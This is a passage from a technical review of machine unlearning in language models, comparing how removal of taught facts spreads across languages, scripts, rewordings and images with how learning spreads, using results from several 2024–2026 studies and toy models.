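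Lu and Koehn (2024), in *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, tested both learning and removal on false news. They trained copies of Llama 3 on 100 news stories, with false details in one of nine languages for each copy. When they asked about these details in the language of the false stories, at least 60 of 100 answers repeated them. When they asked in English, at least 20 did, whatever the original language.

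Unlearning did not spread between languages the way the false answers had. English forget texts removed 90 percent of the false answers in English but only about 55 percent in the language of the false stories. Forget texts in that language removed 97 percent of the false answers in it, but false answers in English rose by 11 percent. Combining forget texts in the two languages removed nearly all false answers everywhere. Lu and Koehn stopped each run once answers about the real news had become 20 percent worse, so the runs may have stopped at different amounts of forgetting.

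### Acquired access and removal

Skow and colleagues made a more controlled comparison in September 2026. They taught TOFU's invented authors to three small models (Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Tiny Aya, which its developers built for many languages). Each copy of a model learned the facts in one of 27 languages. For every copy they also trained a reference without the 20 authors they wanted to remove. On each route, meaning a question language paired with an answer language, two differences describe what happened:

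- acquired access = probability after fine-tuning − probability in the reference
- removal = probability after fine-tuning − probability after unlearning

Removal divided by acquired access gives the share removed, and residual access is the share left.

These numbers are hard to compare unless each method has removed the same amount of access to the facts in the language used for unlearning. A method that has barely begun to work will leave the facts accessible in other languages, and one that has badly damaged the model will seem to have removed them from every language. Skow and colleagues therefore saved each model at frequent intervals and evaluated the first version that had lost at least 95 percent of its acquired access in the language used for unlearning.

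The table shows averages over the models. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that does without the original model's probabilities.

| | Question and answer in the taught language | Only the question in another language | Question and answer in another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning: gain in probability | +0.82 | +0.47 | +0.09 |
| Share removed by SimNPO | 97.2% | 91.0% | 81.8% |
| Share removed by GradDiff | 99.7% | 96.4% | 110.5% |
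| Share removed by RMU | 100.2% | 91.1% | 63.5% |

Learning spread well to questions in other languages but poorly to answers in them. Removal spread almost as well to the questions, with all three methods removing more than 90 percent of the acquired access even though the forget set contained no questions in those languages. When the answer was also in another language, RMU left more than a third of the acquired access, while GradDiff on average pushed the probability of the right answer below its level in the reference.

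Skow and colleagues write that fewer than 20 percent of the alternative routes closed as fully as the trained one. Their figures support this only for RMU, which removed at least 90 percent of the acquired access in 18 percent of the other languages. SimNPO did so in 30 percent and GradDiff in 71 percent. All three methods caused about the same amount of forgetting in the trained language, so the shortfall in other languages depends heavily on the method.

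### Percentages of a small gain

Percentages based on a gain of only 0.09 are unreliable. If acquired access is 0.80, an error of 0.01 in the unlearned probability changes the share removed by about 1 point, but if acquired access is 0.05, the same error changes it by 20 points. Overshooting is also easy on a route with such a small gain. A drop from 0.15 to 0.05, where the reference is 0.10, counts as 200 percent removal and can hide incomplete removal in another language when the two are averaged. GradDiff's average removal of 110.5 percent hides such incomplete results, since each model's worst language still had 26 percent of its acquired access on average. The corresponding figure was 49 percent for SimNPO and 75 percent for RMU.

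The average therefore depends on which languages are included. For some analyses, Skow and colleagues count a language only if the right answer has a probability of at least 0.10 after fine-tuning and at least 0.05 higher than in the reference. All 173 alternative languages pass when only the question changes language, but between 36 and 117 pass, depending on the model, when the answer changes too. They say they use this filter for their rankings of languages but don't say whether they use it for the percentages in the table.

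The learning row also uses a different baseline from the removal rows. It compares the fine-tuned model with the original, which had not been trained on any TOFU authors. The reference model, by contrast, had been trained on the other 180 authors, so it had probably learned how such answers are phrased. Part of the 0.09 gain may come from learning this phrasing, which unlearning was not supposed to remove.

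RMU's two shortfalls are about the same size in absolute terms. It left roughly 9 percent of a gain of 0.47 (about 0.04) when only the question changed language, and 36 percent of a gain of 0.09 (about 0.03) when both did. This comparison is rough because the baselines differ. The leaks are still real in some languages. Russian was the most accessible remaining language in 27 of the 70 models that Skow and colleagues examined after RMU, far more often than chance would explain.

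### Do the same languages gain and lose most?

Skow and colleagues also compared how the languages ranked by gains in learning with how they ranked by losses in unlearning. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two orders were identical. When only the question changed language, the typical correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99 for every combination of model and method. When the answer also changed language, it ranged from 0.60 to 0.90 for SimNPO and GradDiff, and from 0.35 to 0.74 for RMU.

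The symmetry is partial. Removal was largest where learning had added most, but it was not necessarily equally complete everywhere. Suppose one language gains 0.50 and loses 0.40, while another gains 0.10 and loses 0.09. The two languages rank in the same order by gain and by loss, but the first keeps 20 percent of its gain and the second only 10 percent. The correlations are also somewhat inflated because the gain and the loss both include the same fine-tuned probability, so if it happens to be high for one language, both look large.

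### Languages taught directly

A second set of models shows what happens when a fact has been taught in several languages. Skow and colleagues taught each of the three models the facts in six languages at once, using three different sets of six. They then applied SimNPO in one, two or three of those languages and tested the rest. Averaged over all nine models and all choices of languages, the results were:

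| Languages in the forget set | Residual access in the other taught languages |
|---|---|
| One of six | 82% |
| Two of six | 59% |
| Three of six | 36% |

When the model had learned the facts in one language, SimNPO removed about 82 percent of the access that had spread to other languages. When it had learned them in six, unlearning in one removed only 18 percent of the access in the other five. This comparison isn't exact, since the single-language models started with much weaker access in most other languages. The toy model with shared and specific weights behaves similarly, because unlearning one phrasing can remove access through phrasings it wasn't trained on but leaves some access through every other phrasing in the training data.

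Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this result in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*. They taught a Llama 3.1 model recent facts in ten languages, then made it unlearn them in one. For each fact to forget, such as one about Hurricane Helene, they chose a closely related fact to keep, such as one about Hurricane Milton. The scores below measure, from 0 to 1, how much of the right answer's wording appears in the response.

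| Model | Target facts, unlearned language | Target facts, other nine | Related facts, unlearned language | Related facts, other nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Retrained reference | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| NPO | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| SimNPO | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Shao and colleagues call the forgetting incomplete because the target scores are higher in the other nine languages than in the unlearned one. But the scores in all ten languages are below the reference, so by that standard the methods removed too much in every language. NPO and SimNPO preserved related facts in the language of the forget set, where the retain set protected them, but lost nearly half of the score on those facts in the other languages.

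The stopping point probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Skow and colleagues stopped near the reference in the trained language, when most of the access in other languages remained. Shao and colleagues continued well past the reference. Further training can evidently remove access in the other languages, but it also removes access to neighboring facts in those languages.

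### Removal where learning had barely spread

Removal can also spread further than learning appears to have spread. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights about the TOFU authors in one language, then used DPO to make it unlearn two of them in the same language or another. They automatically checked whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. The table shows the results when the forget set was in English.

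| Taught language | Score in that language before unlearning | Score in English before unlearning | Gain when an English question asks for an answer in the taught language | Change in the taught language after unlearning in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 82 | 8 | +11 | 0 |
| Russian | 95 | 12 | +20 | −10 |
| German | 90 | 16 | +33 | −41 |
| Turkish | 99 | 11 | +33 | −55 |

The model taught in Turkish could answer only 11 percent of the questions in English, yet unlearning in English cut its Turkish score by 55 points. From the English scores alone, learning appeared to have hardly spread, and the four languages looked about the same.

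The fourth column makes the result less surprising. The model did better when Xiang and colleagues asked a question in English but told it to answer in the language in which it had learned the fact, especially for German and Turkish. The English question could therefore already lead to the fact, even if the model failed to express the answer in English. Unlearning also spread furthest for German and Turkish. Across all language pairs, the gain from switching the answer language correlated with the spread of unlearning at 0.50. This agrees with Skow and colleagues' finding that learning spreads much more easily to new question languages than to new answer languages. A test that always asks for the answer in the language of the question misses much of what the model has learned.

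The match between learning and unlearning is far from perfect. The model taught in English scored 61 points higher on German questions when it could answer in English, the largest gain of all, but unlearning in German cut its English score by only 17 points. DPO also trains the model to say that it doesn't know, and such refusals might spread between languages more easily than the loss of a fact. However, Xiang and colleagues saw similar patterns with gradient ascent and NPO, and the scores on retained authors hardly changed.

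Other experiments differ on how far unlearning spreads. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) found that unlearning stayed mostly within the language of the forget set. Of the language differences it examined, syntax correlated most strongly with the spread, at 0.35 to 0.40. Lizzo and Heck's *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that most methods failed outside the training language, but subspace projection, which removes selected directions from the model's internal space, did much better.

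Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *$\mu^2$-Bench*, taught and unlearned facts in four languages, then also tested four languages used in neither step. LingTea, a method designed for multilingual unlearning, left the fewest correct answers about the target facts in 8 of 12 comparisons on the trained languages and in 11 of 12 on the untrained ones, where the facts had been learned only indirectly.

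### The same question in another alphabet

Changing the script of a question can be enough to recover an unlearned fact. People write Hindi in both Devanagari, its own script, and Roman letters. Skow and colleagues asked a model in Hindi which genre the invented author Kalkidan Abera mainly writes in. They used the same words in both scripts and scored the same Devanagari answer each time. They then applied unlearning using questions in Roman letters.

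| Script of the question | Probability before unlearning | Probability after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Roman letters | 0.538 | below 0.001 |
| Devanagari | 0.984 | 0.955 |

Before unlearning, the model could retrieve the answer from either spelling. The unlearning update almost exclusively affected the spelling in the forget set, where removal was 0.54, compared with 0.03 for the other spelling.

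The result holds well beyond this one fact. In 16 runs with two model families, the loss on the right answers rose more when the test questions used the same script as the forget set. The difference was 6.05 with SimNPO and 8.26 with RMU. Since the loss is a negative logarithm, an increase of 6.05 divides a probability by about 420. All the runs lasted 100 updates instead of stopping at equal forgetting, so some may have suppressed the matching script far more than necessary.

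Changing the wording within English made a smaller difference. After unlearning, the model assigned the right answer a probability of 0.827 when the prompt was "Tell me the full name of the author born in Baku" (followed by the birth date), and 0.621 when it was "What is the full name …?" with the date before the place.

Skow and colleagues compared nine kinds of rewording in pairs, on the same facts, to find out which leaked most. The kind that made the right answer more likely won each comparison.

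| Kind of rewording | Comparisons won before unlearning | Comparisons won after SimNPO |
|---|---|---|
| Different modal verb, such as "can" or "could" | 77.7% | 67.6% |
| Different use of subordinate clauses | 54.5% | 58.8% |
| Different sentence type, such as a command for a question | 53.7% | 58.1% |
| Different arrangement of the information | 37.3% | 44.2% |
| Different word order | 37.6% | 41.7% |

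Questions with a changed modal verb leaked most in all three model families. But they were also the easiest for the models before unlearning, and their lead over other rewordings shrank afterward. Unlearning seems to have preserved much of the existing order rather than making modal-verb questions especially prone to leaks. The rewordings that rose relative to the others were mostly those that changed the sentence structure, though only by 4 to 7 points.

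Shao and colleagues found even less leakage through rewording. Their models' scores on target facts differed by at most 3.7 points between the questions in the forget set and reworded versions, and the models usually scored lower on the reworded ones. Those models had forgotten far more than the reference required, so there was little left for rewording to recover.

### Choosing the languages for the forget set

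Putting every language into the forget set closes more routes, but it can also make the model's answers unreadable. Skow and colleagues measured both effects on the nine models that had learned the facts in six languages. "Leaked" is the share of answers that fully revealed a target fact, and "gibberish" is the share of unreadable answers to the same questions.

| Languages in the forget set | Leaked | Gibberish | Average fall in probability for retained facts |
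|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 55% | 3% | 0.129 |
| Best three | 20% | 13% | 0.105 |
| All six | 14% | 17% | 0.130 |

Using all six languages left a quarter as much leakage as using English alone, but produced more than five times as much gibberish. It harmed retained facts no more than English alone did, but more than the best three languages did. That last comparison favors the three languages because Skow and colleagues chose them after seeing the results.

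Their method COVER tries to choose good languages for the forget set before unlearning. It measures how similarly the model represents harmless questions in different languages. If a Spanish question has a similarity of 0.9 to its Russian translation and 0.7 to the closest unrelated Russian question, the margin between Spanish and Russian is 0.2. Every language outside the forget set should have a large margin with at least one language inside it. COVER combines several summaries of these margins into a score fitted to 180 earlier unlearning results, and picks the set of languages with the highest score. It doesn't need translations of the facts to be removed.

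On new TOFU authors, COVER's choice of three languages reduced residual access in the other three by 8 to 27 percent compared with the average choice. Choosing the three languages that work best individually was less reliable. In one test with Llama, 32 percent of answers leaked with that method, compared with 26 percent with COVER, perhaps because languages that work well individually can cover the same routes.

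Not all the gains come from the fitted score. For Tiny Aya and Qwen, a simpler rule based only on the margins chose the same languages. For Llama, reusing the best set from an earlier request did as well or better. On real news articles with human translations, COVER reduced residual access by at most 6 percent. COVER can improve a small forget set, but three well-chosen languages aren't equivalent to six.

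### From text to images and back

A model that processes both text and images can reach a fact about a person through a photograph, without the person's name. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced the UNLINK-VL benchmark to test such routes. It covers 250 people, landmarks, films and other subjects that the models recognized by name and by picture. For example, one version of a question asks where Taylor Swift was born, while the other shows her photograph and asks where the person in it was born.

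Liu and colleagues unlearned facts using either text alone or text that referred to a picture, and tested with different pictures. Unlearning always worked less well on the kind of question it hadn't been trained on. For example, with full NPO training on Qwen3-VL, text-only unlearning reduced accuracy by 41 percent on text questions and 14 percent on picture questions. Unlearning with pictures reduced it by 45 percent on picture questions and 26 percent on text questions. The eight runs covered four methods, each training either all the weights or small additions to them. On average, the reduction from text-only unlearning was 21 percentage points smaller on picture questions than on text questions, and the reduction from unlearning with pictures was 12 points smaller on text questions than on picture questions.

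Liu and colleagues can't say whether learning had the same imbalance. The models learned the facts in pretraining, where the facts may have appeared in articles, captions or both, and the study had no model retrained without them for comparison.

Their results for subjects the models should have retained also change how the transfer can be interpreted. The table gives the average fall in accuracy over the same eight runs, in percentage points.

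| Unlearned with | Tested with | Target subjects | Retained subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 25 | 11 |
| Text | Pictures | 7 | 8 |
| Pictures | Pictures | 26 | 10 |
| Pictures | Text | 16 | 9 |

Unlearning with pictures affected text questions about the targets nearly twice as much as text questions about other subjects, so some of the removal carried over to text. Text-only unlearning lowered accuracy on picture questions by about the same amount for targets and for everything else, so most of the apparent weak transfer from text to pictures may be general damage to the model.

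## Why might removal spread differently from learning?

When unlearning leaves a fact accessible in another wording, language or direction, the method may be at fault, but some gaps would appear even if every unlearning step exactly mirrored a learning step. The cause matters because adding examples to the forget set can close a gap that comes from narrow examples, but may do little if the method only hides answers.

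### Fewer texts to forget than to learn from

A model usually learns a fact from far more texts than anyone can put in a forget set. For example, nobody can list every page from which Llama 3 learned when Stephen King was born. In the toy model with shared and specific weights, a forget set that omits some of the texts leaves part of the fact behind, even though the updates are perfectly symmetric. Skow and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation. They taught models facts in six languages, and the more languages the forget set covered, the less access the models kept to those facts in the remaining languages.

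A forget set can also include too few wordings of an answer. Suppose a model replies "Richard Perry" to the question about Reid Perry's father 60 percent of the time, "His father is Richard Perry" 30 percent of the time, and something else 10 percent of the time. If unlearning lowers only the score of the first reply until it almost never appears, the others share its probability in their old proportions. The second reply then rises to 0.3 ÷ 0.4, or 75 percent. Learning has the opposite effect. Ren and Sutherland saw that training on an answer took probability away from rewordings of it. In real models the same weights produce both replies, so the second may fall along with the first. Yu and colleagues found that the lost probability can move to rewordings of the same answer or to different answers, depending on the order of the model's earlier training.

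But narrow forget sets can't fully explain why removal spreads differently from learning. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas's models kept part of a skill even after training on random answers to the same questions that had taught it. In Wu and colleagues' experiments with gradient ascent, unlearning with three new wordings of a fact was hardly more selective than unlearning with one.

### Gradient ascent speeds up where learning slows down

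A model computes a score for each possible answer and turns the scores into probabilities. If the right answer is one token long and has probability p, a learning step raises its score by the learning rate times (1 − p), and a gradient-ascent step lowers it by the same amount. The change is 0.01 times the learning rate at p = 0.99 and 0.99 times the learning rate at p = 0.01.

At any given probability, a learning step and a gradient ascent step are therefore exact opposites. But learning starts with large steps that shrink as the answer becomes certain, while gradient ascent starts with tiny steps that grow as the answer becomes less likely. If a retrained reference would give the answer a probability of 0.10, gradient ascent reaches that point with steps at 90 percent of their maximum size and continues past it.

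On the smallest TOFU task, Zhang and colleagues found that gradient ascent came closest to the retrained model at the sixth step, then quickly moved away. Wang and colleagues attribute the damage to gradient ascent putting too much weight on tokens that are already improbable, so their version gives those tokens less weight. They measured extraction strength, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the model can complete an answer after being given less of it. When they removed 5 percent of TOFU from Llama 2, plain gradient ascent lowered the score on the target facts from 0.77 to 0 and on retained facts from 0.83 to 0.03. The weighted version lowered the target score almost as far, to 0.005, but lowered the retained score only to 0.47.

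The slow start may also help explain why recently learned material is harder to unlearn. Yu and colleagues trained five Llama and Qwen models in four stages, which taught them to follow instructions, answer questions about TOFU's fictional authors, solve math word problems, and refuse unsafe requests. They changed only when the refusal stage came, then unlearned exactly the refusals it had taught. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and method, unlearning was slowest when the refusal stage had come last. Gradient ascent on the Llama model with 8 billion weights lowered the average log probability of the refusals and 20 rewordings by 14.9 when the model had learned the refusals first, but by only 2.9 when it had learned them last.

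Models that had just learned to refuse were probably almost certain to do so, which would make the first unlearning steps small. This can't be the whole explanation, because some models started with nearly identical predictions and still diverged. The breadth of the forget set can't explain the difference, because it was the same in every run and matched what the model had learned.

### Aiming past the retrained model

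Methods such as GradDiff also train on the retain set, but their target is still not the retrained reference. *Loss is Not Behavior* (2026) describes these methods as minimizing the retain loss minus ρ times the forget loss, where ρ sets the strength of the ascent. Retraining corresponds to ρ = 0, so any ρ above zero changes the target.

The size of the change depends on how much the retained data resemble the forget set. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues derive exact solutions for a simple classifier. We can apply them to an example in which 100 of 110 training examples support the same positive weight w, and someone asks to remove ten of those 100. Each example that supports w has a loss of e^(−w), and a penalty of w²/4 keeps the weight small.

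| Training objective | Resulting weight |
|---|---|
| All 110 examples | 0.809 |
| The 100 retained examples | 0.805 |
| Retained examples minus forget examples (GradDiff) | −0.259 |

Retraining hardly changes the weight, because 90 examples still support it. GradDiff reverses the weight's sign, because it averages the forget and retain sets separately, which gives the ten forget examples as much influence as all the retained ones. Unlearning who Reid Perry's father is could cause a milder version of this problem, since a model retrained on the retained data would still predict the surname.

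Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also compared 100 unlearned image classifiers with 100 retrained ones. Most settings of gradient ascent, with or without training on retained images, either barely changed the classifiers or badly damaged them. For one forget set with 0.2 percent of the data, some settings brought the classifiers closer to the retrained ones without breaking them, but this took about a quarter of the computation needed for retraining.

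### How NPO's pressure fades

NPO reduces this overshooting by multiplying each gradient-ascent update by 2p^β/(p^β + p₀^β), where p is the answer's current probability and p₀ is its original probability. But this weight depends only on the wordings in the forget set, so the updates shrink once those wordings are improbable, even if the model still gives the answer in other wordings.

Suppose a trained wording and an untrained one both start at a probability of 0.80, and the untrained wording always loses half as much log probability as the trained one. Suppose also that a gradient-ascent step lowers the trained wording's log probability by 0.1. The table uses β = 1.

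| Trained wording | Untrained wording | NPO weight | Gradient-ascent steps | NPO steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 14 | about 20 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 28 | about 90 |
| 0.008 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 46 | about 520 |
| 0.00008 | 0.008 | 0.0002 | 92 | about 50,000 |

NPO takes about 5 × (d + e^d − 1) steps to lower the trained wording's log probability by d, while gradient ascent takes 10 × d. After 90 NPO steps, the trained wording would look nearly forgotten, but the untrained wording would still have a probability of 0.20. With a smaller β, NPO's updates stay large for longer. With β = 0.5, the value Wang and colleagues chose for TOFU, reaching the last row would take about 1,000 steps.

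Adding the second wording to the forget set would help because training on it would lower its probability directly, and because it would have its own weight. At a probability of 0.20, that weight is 0.40, more than three times the first wording's weight at a probability of 0.05.

Ordinary learning also stops making large updates once the trained wording is nearly certain, even if other wordings still fail. NPO resembles learning in this respect more than gradient ascent does, but it slows down at a different point because its weight compares the answer's current probability with its original probability, not with the probability a retrained model would give it. If the answer started at 0.80 and a retrained model would give it 0.40, NPO's updates would still have two thirds of their initial weight on reaching that level. If a retrained model would give it 0.0008, NPO would have almost stopped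 long before getting there.

When Wang and colleagues removed 5 percent of TOFU from Llama 2, the average weight dropped rapidly from 1 towards 0. But their extraction scores don't show that much more knowledge could be extracted with other wordings. NPO reduced the score on target facts from 0.77 to 0.076 in the original wording and from 0.41 to 0.080 in a reworded version. The score on retained facts fell from 0.83 to 0.17 in the same run, so general damage may have made some target facts harder to extract with other wordings. The falling weight is a plausible cause of incomplete removal, but these results don't isolate its effect.

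### What the retain loss holds in place

Training on retained facts protects the weights those facts use. If the target fact uses the same weights, this training can confine unlearning to whatever is specific to the forget set.

In the toy model, a fact taught in nine phrasings has a shared weight of 3.6 and a specific weight of 0.4 for each phrasing, so each phrasing scores 4. Unlearning one phrasing to a score of 0 normally lowers the other eight to 2. But if retained facts also need the shared weight and the retain loss holds it at 3.6, the first phrasing's specific weight must fall to −3.6 to bring its score to 0. The other eight phrasings then stay at 4, though a test on the first phrasing alone would show complete removal.

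Experimenters who teach a fact by fine-tuning on it alone use no retain loss, so the two procedures do differ in this respect. The evidence that the retain loss limits removal in practice is mixed. Zhang and colleagues removed 10 percent of TOFU with NPO and varied the weight of the retain loss. Raising it from 0 to 2 brought the model's answers about the target authors closer to those of the retrained model, but raising it from 2 to 5 made the match worse. They argue that moderate retain training preserves the form of the answers, so the model gives fluent wrong answers as a retrained model would, while a heavy retain loss outweighs the unlearning. The best weight also depends on the task, as a weight of 12 worked well when they removed 90 percent of TOFU.

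Peleg and colleagues' results also suggest that retaining and forgetting don't simply conflict. Their PDU model recalled fewer Challenger facts in reverse when each forget question had a matching retain question. A well-chosen retain set may help the model separate the features to keep from those to change, instead of blocking changes to every feature the retain set shares with the target.

### Hidden answers and lost facts

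*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), distinguishes between suppressing a behavior, weakening the internal representation behind it, and matching a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. The survey concludes that none of the gradient-based methods it reviewed achieves the third.

Refusal training is the clearest case of suppression. Wang and colleagues tested a version that trains the model on replacement answers. It raised the extraction strength of the true answers in all six combinations of two models and three forget-set sizes. On Llama 2 with 5 percent of TOFU, extraction strength rose from 0.77 to 0.84 for the original wording and from 0.41 to 0.49 for new wordings. Such training teaches the model to begin its reply differently, but does not train it to stop once the true answer has begun. Peleg and colleagues address this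 weakness with interrupted answers, which train the model to refuse partway through.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a model could behave exactly like one that never learned the material and still contain it. They used small language models of 100 million weights, training one on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained two more models to reproduce the English-only model's outputs on both languages, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

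The model that started from bilingual weights and the one that started from random weights both ended up giving almost the same outputs as the English-only model. But when Lee and colleagues trained them on Korean for up to 500 steps, the first learned it much faster, while the second learned about as slowly as the English-only model. The researchers got the same result when they tried to remove multiplication and division. Since the outputs were almost the same before this training, the first model must have kept something useful in its weights. The experiment removed a whole language or skill, so we can't infer from it how much of a single fact would remain.

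Larger models also regain lost material quickly. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, removed research abstracts and program code from a model with 6 billion weights. Their mildest gradient-ascent run lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9 to 65.4 percent. A single pass of further training on the forget set brought accuracy back to about 77 percent for several methods. This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than Lee and colleagues' result, because the extra training used the forget set itself and the study had no comparison model learning the material for the first time. Xu and colleagues also found one case in which forgetting seemed permanent without harming other abilities.

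Suppression doesn't always make removal narrow. The refusals in Peleg and colleagues' study also covered reverse questions that models could still answer after other methods. Suppression also doesn't require a special unlearning method. In the toy model, plain gradient ascent on one phrasing partly cancels the shared knowledge instead of removing it. Ordinary learning can hide facts too, as O'Neill and colleagues found with facts their models had learned earlier.

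### Comparing unlearned with retrained models

An unlearned model that matches a retrained model's outputs may still differ from it internally. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, studied this in image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain many times. They removed one class of images and compared the activations in each unlearned classifier with those in ten retrained ones. Their similarity score is 1 when the activations have the same structure.

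| Classifier | Accuracy on the removed class | Similarity to retrained classifiers on that class |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65% | 0.58 |
| Another retrained classifier | 0% | 0.80 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 0.52 |
| SSD | 0% | 0.60 |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 0.63 |

The last three rows are unlearning methods, and by accuracy alone all three look as successful as retraining. However, SSD's internal activations had moved only slightly towards those of the retrained classifiers, and SCRUB's were further from them than the original classifier's were. Activations can differ without affecting what anyone can recover, but Yong and colleagues found that the removed class could return faster under further training.

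One reason for the mismatch is that retraining without the forget set can teach a model something new as well as remove what it had learned. *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) proves this for a small model whose inputs contain two clues to the right label. The first clue is always right. The second is right in the retained data and wrong in the forget set, with strengths chosen so that it is useless on average across all the data. A model trained on everything learns only the first clue. Without the forget set, however small that set is, the second clue becomes useful, and a retrained model relies on it so heavily that the first is negligible by comparison.

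An unlearning method must then teach the model to use a clue it never used. Dolgova and colleagues show that gradient ascent eventually reaches the same balance between the clues as retraining. But when the first clue is strong enough, or the model's initial weights are small enough, this takes almost as long as retraining from scratch. Training on random labels never reaches that balance. In retraining, the strength of the first clue relative to the second goes to zero, but with random labels it approaches (1 − ε)/(2ε), where ε is the fraction of the data in the forget set. For a forget set of 5 percent, that limit is 9.5.

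They also tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier after removing 20 of its 100 classes, a fifth of the training data. They looked for features (patterns of activation across images) that appeared in repeated training runs. None of the methods closely recovered the retrained models' features on the removed classes. To see whether this mattered, they froze each model's features and trained a new final layer to recognize flowers. Accuracy was 90.3 percent with the retrained models' features and between 75.5 and 89.7 percent with the unlearned models' features. For one method, adding the missing features recovered most of the lost accuracy, but adding random ones did not.

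These results concern the removal of whole classes of images. When the target is an isolated fact about an invented person, the retained data contains few new clues for the model to learn, so unlearning the fact may require little new learning. The problem is more likely with real knowledge, where other facts can support the same answer.

### First learned, first lost

*Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* tested mixtures of a language model's original and unlearned weights on MUSE, a benchmark that uses news articles and books. As the mixture moved toward the unlearned weights, verbatim recall fell before knowledge of the content did.

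If learning and unlearning updates are symmetric, exact wording should be the first thing a model learns and the first it loses, because a learning step on a text helps that text most and an ascent step on it harms that text most. Running learning in reverse would give a different order. Allen-Zhu and Li's models memorized biographies before they could answer questions about them, so a reversed run would lose the answers first. The order found on MUSE fits symmetric updates, although mixing weights doesn't reproduce the path that unlearning took.

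The study also mixed unlearned weights with retrained ones. If two models work in similar ways, mixtures of them should behave much like the models themselves. For most methods, forgetting changed abruptly as the mixture shifted from one model to the other, which suggests that they reach their results differently from retraining. Only NPO resembled retraining on this test. Its updates weaken as the model forgets, which may leave the fact retrievable through some wordings, but also seems to keep the model from reaching a state that no training run would have produced.

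### Separate storage makes the other gaps wider

If a model stores a fact's two directions ("A is B" and "B is A") or its different formats separately, this limits how far learning spreads just as much as it limits unlearning. When training covered both directions but the forget set covers only one, the other can remain in the model. Separate storage therefore makes a narrow forget set a bigger problem, but it doesn't make unlearning updates spread differently from learning updates.

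The unlearning objective also affects how removal spreads. Peleg and colleagues' methods left very different amounts of reverse recall in the same model, so storage can't explain every difference either.

### Which causes are true asymmetries?

The table sorts the causes by whether they would still leave gaps if each unlearning step on a text were the exact opposite of a learning step on that text.

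| Cause | Still present with opposite steps? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow forget set | Yes | Training used routes that unlearning never touches |
| Separate storage | Yes | Steps in one direction or format don't reach the other, in learning or in unlearning |
| Specific weights that cancel shared knowledge | Yes | Gradient ascent changes both kinds of weight |
| New features needed to match retraining | Yes | Undoing steps on the forget set doesn't teach what retraining would |
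| No stopping point in gradient ascent | Yes | The steps are opposite, but they grow as the answer disappears |
| NPO's fading weight | No | It rescales the steps according to the original model's probabilities |
| Retain loss | No | It adds a force that was absent when the fact was taught alone |
| Refusals and random activations | No | They train the model towards a new target |

The last three explanations involve true asymmetries in the updates. The missing stopping point is an asymmetry in goals, since learning ends when the answer is certain and removal should end at the reference. The evidence is strongest for narrow forget sets, because adding languages to the forget set closed routes to the facts in models whose training the experimenters controlled. It is also strong for refusal training, which changed what the models said without making the true answers harder to extract. Nobody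 has measured how much of the remaining gap comes from the retain loss or from NPO's fading weight.

One way to test whether removal spreads differently from learning would be to teach a model facts in several phrasings, then unlearn them with exactly the same phrasings. The unlearning would use plain gradient ascent and stop when the model's performance on those phrasings matched that of a reference model retrained without the facts. If the model could still recall the facts through other phrasings, the cause could not be a narrow forget set, a retain loss or a refusal. Adding the retain loss, and then replacing gradient ascent with NPO, would show how much each change contributes to the remaining recall.
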